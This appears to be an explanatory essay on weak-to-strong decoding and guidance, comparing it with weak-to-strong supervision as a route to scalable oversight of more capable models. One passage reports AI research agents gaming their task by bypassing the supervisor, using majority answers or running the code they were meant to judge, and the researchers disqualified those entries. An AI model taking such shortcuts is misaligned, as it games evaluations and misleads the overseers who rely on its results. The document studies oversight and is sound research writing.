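*Well Begun is Half Done* (Song, Wei and colleagues, 2025) introduces Weak-to-Strong Decoding, which doesn't combine the models' probabilities. A small aligned model drafts the start of the answer, and the large base model writes the rest. The reasoning is that a base model rarely begins an answer well but can continue a good beginning.

The large model computes the probability it would have given each token in the draft. The software takes the geometric mean of these probabilities over a moving window of six tokens. Once the mean reaches 0.8, the large model takes over. Drafts can be at most 512 tokens long.

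Song and colleagues trained the drafter, Pilot-3B, with DPO on about 31,000 prompts. For comparison, the table includes ARGS, which applies a reward model at every token. The AlpacaEval figures are length-controlled win rates.

| Base model | AlpacaEval: alone / ARGS / Pilot-3B opening | School mathematics: alone / Pilot-3B opening |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (70B) | 2.45 / 1.20 / 20.13 | 82.18 / 82.18 |
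| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 2.48 / 3.50 / 23.65 | 82.34 / 82.49 |
| Gemma 2 (27B) | 3.33 / 4.27 / 23.32 | 82.56 / 85.52 |

ARGS lowered other scores much more consistently. On Anthropic-HH, for example, it cut the Llama 3 model's win rate from 60.35% to 30.98%, while a drafted opening raised it to 96.48%. The drafted opening did not make the large model worse at mathematics, although DPO had made Pilot-3B itself worse at it. The large model took over early in most mathematics answers, so the drafter had little chance to introduce errors into the calculation.

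On AlpacaEval, the large model took over later, and stricter conditions for the handover raised the score. Longer drafts apparently helped, so some of the improvement may come from the text Pilot-3B wrote. In a sample of 100 answers, 57% of handovers came when the draft was already giving a detailed answer.

As Song and colleagues warn, a bad opening can still mislead the large model. The large model can assign as high a probability to a fluent mistake as to a correct sentence, so the handover test doesn't protect against this. After the handover, the small model can't do further harm, but it also can't correct the large model's mistakes.

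### What each gate lets through

The table shows the right token's probability in the opening case and in its reverse, where M gives the right token 0.3 and the guide gives it 0.9. An open gate uses the product with a weight of 1, and a closed gate uses M alone. These gates are simplified, since *Nudging* and TUSA act differently once guidance is on.

| Rule for using the guide | M right, guide wrong | M wrong, guide right |
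|---|---|---|
| At every token | 0.21 | 0.79 |
| Only if M is unsure | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Only if the guide is confident | 0.21 | 0.79 |

A gate based on M's confidence, as in *Nudging*, BlendIn and sparse junction steering, protects the large model's knowledge but lets its confident mistakes through, including harmful answers that the base model begins with high confidence. Where M is unsure, the gate also lets in the guide's errors, which a small model is most likely to make on hard questions. A gate based on the guide's confidence, as in TUSA, can correct a confident large model, but it lets through the guide's confident mistakes and leaves M's errors in place wherever the guide is unsure. The Residual Alignment Model's KL gate would exclude the guide in both cases, because the two models disagree too much.

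Gan and colleagues tested a filter that required evidence from both models. It accepted the guide's token only if the token was among the base model's top candidates and the guide was more confident than the base model. With Gemma guiding Gemma, the mathematics score fell from 66% under *Nudging* to 41%, and with Qwen guiding Llama, the TruthfulQA score fell from 48% to 22%. The filter removed useful corrections along with mistakes, since neither model's confidence directly measures whether a token is right.

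## Guiding a strong model and training it on weak labels

Weak-to-strong guidance takes its name from earlier research on weak-to-strong supervision, in which a large model trains on labels produced by a smaller one. The purpose of that research was to study how people could supervise models more capable than themselves.

### The original experiment

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the approach in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). Training from human feedback works as long as people can tell good behaviour from bad. If a model writes a million lines of complicated code, nobody can reliably check whether the code is safe or does what the user asked. Models like that did not exist in 2023, so the researchers let a small model play the part of the human supervisor and a larger model the part of the superhuman system:

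1. They fine-tuned a small model on correct labels and had it label new examples. Its errors on these stand for the errors people would make.
2. They fine-tuned a large model, the student, on the small model's labels.
3. They fine-tuned another copy of the large model on correct labels, to find the best score it could reach.

The result is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (large model with correct labels − weak supervisor)

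A PGR of 0 means that the student is no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means that the weak labels worked as well as correct ones. Burns and colleagues had reason to expect a PGR above 0, because a model that can write complicated code probably already represents whether the code follows the instructions. If so, the weak labels only have to indicate which task to perform.

They used models from the GPT-4 family whose pretraining computation spanned seven orders of magnitude.

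| Task | PGR with plain training on weak labels | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language classification tasks | Above 20% even with very weak supervisors, often above 50% for the largest students | A confidence loss, which raised the median from about 25% to nearly 80% for the smallest supervisor and largest student |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, up to more than 40% when the two models were close in size | Going through models of intermediate size, each labelling data for the next |
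| Predicting people's preferences between ChatGPT answers | About 10%, almost never above 20% | First training on the text of the conversations without the preferences, which added roughly 10–20 points |

The preference task is the closest to real alignment training, and it had the poorest results.

The confidence loss lets the student disagree with its supervisor. For a yes-or-no question, the training target becomes

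(1 − α) · weak label + α · student's own prediction, rounded to 0 or 1

with α rising to 0.75 for the largest students. If the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.4 and the student's rounded prediction is "yes", the target is 0.85. This is an average of two models' opinions. Burns and colleagues also tried a product, in which the target is the two models' probabilities multiplied together and rescaled, as in steering. With 0.4 from the supervisor and 0.8 from the student, that target is 0.73. In preliminary tests on two language tasks, the product did better than plain training but worse than the average.

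Students need this kind of help because training rewards them for copying their supervisors. With unlimited weak labels, a student should learn to imitate its supervisor perfectly, giving a PGR of zero. On the preference task, when the gap between the models was large, the student's accuracy often began to fall before it had seen all the data once. Larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's errors than smaller ones did, which is encouraging but may not hold for future models. As Burns and colleagues point out, those models will have had much practice predicting what people say, including their mistakes, whereas the students in the experiments had no practice predicting small models.

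They also worried that the large models had probably met similar tasks in pretraining, which would make the knowledge easier to bring out. To check this, they used labels from AlexNet, an old image classifier with 56.6% accuracy, to train a simple classifier on top of a model trained without labels. This student reached 64.2%, compared with 74.9% when trained on correct labels, so the effect does not depend entirely on earlier exposure to the task. But in chess, some students with much weaker supervisors did worse than the same model without any fine-tuning.

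### When weak labels work

Later work confirms that students often outperform their supervisors. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) trained 12 pairs of models on 15 datasets and found that, after allowing for accuracy, students gained more on tasks where their predictions differed more from the supervisor's. Some of the gain therefore seems to come from information that the supervisor has and the student lacks. They also found that different language models make more similar mistakes as the models improve, so a supervisor and student from the same generation may get the same things wrong.

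Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, explain mathematically why a supervisor's accuracy is a poor guide to its usefulness. In their main case, the student is a linear model that can represent some patterns and not others. The average squared errors are then

supervisor's error = copied part + filtered part

student's error = A + copied part

The student copies the part of the supervisor's error that it can represent and filters out the rest. It would also make some error, A, even with correct labels, so it beats its supervisor only if the part it filters out is larger than A. In one example, supervisors with the same error of 5 lead to a student error of either 3 or 6. This happens if A is 2 and the supervisor's error has parts of 4 and 1. The student's error is 3 if it filters out the 4 and copies the 1, and 6 if it does the reverse.

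These equations are an idealisation, since a fine-tuned language model isn't linear, but they reveal a problem for oversight. Li and Cai construct two situations in which the supervisor makes exactly the same predictions, and so does the student, yet the student beats the supervisor in the first and does worse in the second. A limited number of trustworthy labels can distinguish the two situations, but unlabelled data can't, however much of it there is.

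Several papers describe ways that training on weak labels can fail. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) tested image classifiers on 19 kinds of corrupted photographs, and the student did worse than its supervisor on 11 of them. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) identifies a regime in which the student improves on its supervisor only if the number of weak labels is within a certain range, so adding too many removes the gain. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) warns against training the strong model for too long. In the statistical framework of *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025), training on weak labels does not converge on the right answer, because the labels are biased.

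### Better use of weak labels

The main improvement has been to distinguish among weak labels. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) uses a separate classifier to help select which ones to use. With GPT-2 as the supervisor, this method reached a PGR of 64.8% on science questions, compared with 61.0% for the confidence loss, and 14.9% on yes-or-no reading questions, compared with −10.8%.

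*Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) trains a small network to estimate from the supervisor's internal activations whether each of its labels is right. The student then trains only on the labels with the highest estimates. On a set of multiple-choice benchmarks, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 student scored 87.1% with this method and 87.0% when trained on correct labels. Its 0.6-billion-parameter supervisor scored 52.6%. But 98% of the labels that the method kept were right, and it needed correct labels from a related benchmark to find them. The experiment therefore shows that software can pick out a weak model's good labels, but provides less evidence on whether a strong model can overcome bad ones.

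Anthropic had AI agents work on this problem. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, used a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters to supervise one with 4 billion on predicting preferences between chat answers. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five more days and reached 0.97. The agents could submit as many attempts as they liked for scoring, so part of that figure may come from selecting lucky results, but luck can't explain all of it because the best method also worked on other subjects. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that this method had a PGR of 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in programming. The second-best method reached 0.75 in mathematics but made programming worse, and a trial with Claude Sonnet 4 brought no significant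 improvement.

One of the agents' methods, which reached a PGR of 0.78, multiplies probabilities much as steering does. It uses Bayes' rule to compute a new label for each example. For each possible answer, it multiplies the strong model's probability for that answer by the estimated probability that the supervisor would give its label if that answer were correct. When the supervisor is unreliable, the second factor is nearly the same for every answer, so the strong model's judgement determines the new label.

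Some agents found unintended ways to do without the supervisor. One noticed that the most common answer to a math problem was usually correct and told the strong model to choose it. Another ran the code it was supposed to judge. The researchers disqualified these entries.

Training a strong model without a supervisor can also be a legitimate method. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) fine-tunes a model on its own labels, chosen to be coherent with one another. This matched training on correct labels for checking school mathematics, judging truthfulness and predicting preferences. If a strong model can do that without any supervisor, a high PGR on similar tasks may mostly reflect what the model already knew rather than what the weak labels taught it.

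### Five differences from guidance

| | Weak-to-strong supervision | Weak-to-strong guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Model that training changes | The strong model | Only the small guide |
| Source of the labels | The weak model | Whoever labelled the guide's training data, which may be people, a program or a stronger model |
| What runs at deployment | The strong model alone | Both models, at every token |
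| How the weak model's errors enter | Through the training labels, where the student may copy them or filter them out | Through the next-token probabilities of each reply |
| What the strong model retains | Most of its abilities, though training may alter any of them | Everything, including what developers would like to remove |

Which method works better can depend on the kind of errors the weak model makes. Suppose it gets a certain kind of yes-or-no question wrong 20% of the time, at random. A student that learns the most common answer for that kind of question will get all of them right, because the correct labels outnumber the wrong ones. Used as a guide, the same weak model would push one reply in five toward the wrong answer. If the weak model always gets this kind of question wrong, the student will learn the mistake and repeat it even without its supervisor. With guidance, the strong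 model's own probabilities still contribute to every reply and can outweigh the guide's.

It is less clear how training on weak labels affects the rest of the strong model. Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove that in two-layer networks it preserves features from pretraining that standard fine-tuning can erase. Burns and colleagues found that it can make the right answers easier to extract. They trained a linear classifier, with correct labels, on the strong model's internal activations. The classifier's average accuracy was 72% before the strong model was fine-tuned and 78% after it was fine-tuned on weak labels, compared with 82% for a model fully fine-tuned on correct labels. Guidance does not change the strong model's weights, so the guide has to run for every reply.

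### Two measures of recovery

Papers on both methods report the share of a performance gap that the method recovers, but the baseline is usually the unguided strong model for guidance and the weak supervisor for supervision.

Take invented scores of 0.50 for the weak model, 0.60 for the strong model before any steering or training, 0.74 for the result and 0.80 for the strong model with full tuning:

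- guidance measure: (0.74 − 0.60) / (0.80 − 0.60) = 70%
- supervision measure (PGR): (0.74 − 0.50) / (0.80 − 0.50) = 80%

The same result looks better on the second measure because the weak model starts lower. The strong model would have a PGR of 33% without any intervention.

With real models the difference can be far larger. *Trust Functions* studies supervision but measures improvement from the untrained strong model's score, and it reports the scores needed for both calculations. A 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model scored 43.1%. The 13-billion-parameter version scored 73.8% before training, 74.7% after training on the small model's unfiltered labels, and 81.2% after training on correct labels. Training on the weak labels therefore gave 12% of the improvement that correct labels gave, but the PGR is 83%, almost entirely because the strong model already scored far above the small one before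 training.

The bias reverses when the strong model initially scores below the weak one. When proxy-tuning steered the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 on open-ended instructions, it recovered 95% of the gap between the untuned model and the large chat model, but only 19% of the gap between the small chat model and the large one. A recovery figure is hard to interpret unless the paper also reports how the strong and weak models each score on their own.

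### What GenARM's result exemplifies

Xu and colleagues write that steering a large model with a small aligner "exemplifies weak-to-strong generalization", citing Burns and colleagues. This statement combines several claims, some better supported than others.

The guide was small, with a tenth of the parameters of the largest model it steered, but it was not necessarily weak at its job, which was to tell better answers from worse ones. It had trained on preference data and the large model had not, so it may well have been the better judge. The paper doesn't compare the two models' accuracy at this task.

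The preferences didn't come from a weak source either. They came from UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 rated answers from several language models. According to *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025), GPT-4 scored four answers to each prompt for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. The answer with the highest overall score became the chosen one, and a random one of the other three became the rejected one. *UltraFeedback* (2023) reports that GPT-4 saw all four answers at once when it gave the detailed ratings, which helped it apply the same standard to each.

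UltraFeedback seems to be useful because of GPT-4's judgement. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) compared training on answers from the dataset's highest-scoring, middle and lowest-scoring models and found little difference. The paper concludes that GPT-4's choices between answers probably matter more than the quality of the models that wrote them.

This alone doesn't rule out the comparison, since Burns and colleagues also trained their weak supervisors on correct labels. But they measured how often those supervisors were wrong, because the experiment was about the effect of their errors. Nobody measured how much of GPT-4's judgement the GenARM guide failed to learn. A model with 7 billion parameters may learn preferences about tone, detail and format almost perfectly, in which case the large model received strong supervision through a small model.

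The term "generalization" also doesn't quite fit GenARM. In the original experiment, the strong model learned from flawed labels and then did better than its supervisor, whereas GenARM doesn't train the large model. The two models together may still outperform the guide, which would be useful, but Xu and colleagues didn't score the guide alone.

A version of GPT-4 also judged the comparisons behind the win rates. Goel and colleagues tested nine open models as judges and found that all of them gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after controlling for accuracy. A guide trained on GPT-4's preferences could similarly get higher marks from a GPT-4 judge. Any such bias would affect the recovered share less than the raw win rates, because the DPO model in the comparison learned from the same dataset.

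GenARM shows that a small model can pass supervision to a larger one. Xie and colleagues, who steer image and video generators with small models, say more carefully that the guide "need not be strong; it need only have absorbed the reward". To test whether weak judgement is enough, researchers could train two guides of the same size, one on GPT-4's preferences and one on those of a labeller less capable than the model to be steered. Burns and colleagues were looking for the kind of result in which the second guide also made the large model better than both the guide and its labeller.

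### Guidance as a form of oversight

Zhu and colleagues, who developed the TUSA gate, present small guides as a means of scalable oversight, the supervision of systems whose work people can't check directly. A guide is a separate component, so its owners can test it on its own, correct it and use it with several large models, whereas DPO ties the preferences to the model it trains. The large model also never trains against its overseer, so it can't learn the overseer's weaknesses that way. But someone can just as easily swap in a worse guide, because the method works for any target, including undesirable ones.

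Software can also record both models' probabilities at every token and calculate exactly how much the guide changed the result. In an example from Xu and colleagues, a guide trained for harmlessness gave high scores to "respect" and "kind" and low scores to "ignore" and "cruel" in two answers about dealing with people who disagree. Such a record shows where the guide changed the probabilities but not why, since the guide is itself a neural network with billions of parameters.

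One objection to guiding is that it leaves the large model unchanged, so anyone who has the weights can run it without the guide and get the original behaviour back. A company that offers the model only through its own servers can keep the guide on, and can later train a single model to imitate the guided output. This is a reasonable answer if the concern is users, but it doesn't help if the weights leak or if the concern is what the large model has learned to do in situations the guide fails to recognise.

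I find the other objection more serious. The guide has to identify what matters one token at a time, before the text is complete.

A flaw in a long program may come from the way many ordinary-looking lines interact. If the guide can't detect the flaw, it gives the safe and unsafe versions similar probabilities, so which version the product favors depends mostly on the large model's probabilities.

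Supporters of guidance reply that judging is often easier than writing, so a guide may detect a problem in code that it could not have written. They add that a guide can score longer passages, as in weak-to-strong search, or act only where it is confident. Zhu and colleagues found their guide to be close to guessing on most tokens, but it had only 4 million parameters, so it is poor evidence about larger guides. A guide may even lead the large model to use knowledge it already has, as when steering led a large model to check its own reasoning.

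That last reply comes closest to the original hope for weak-to-strong supervision, that a weak overseer could bring out knowledge it lacks. But prompting a check only partly makes up for the missing knowledge, because the guide still can't distinguish a correct conclusion from a wrong one. A student trained on weak labels can in principle learn to do so from its own knowledge, although Burns and colleagues recovered least on preference judgements. With either method, overseers would need some cases with known answers, such as programs with planted flaws, to find out whether the strong model is doing better than the weak one or repeating its mistakes.
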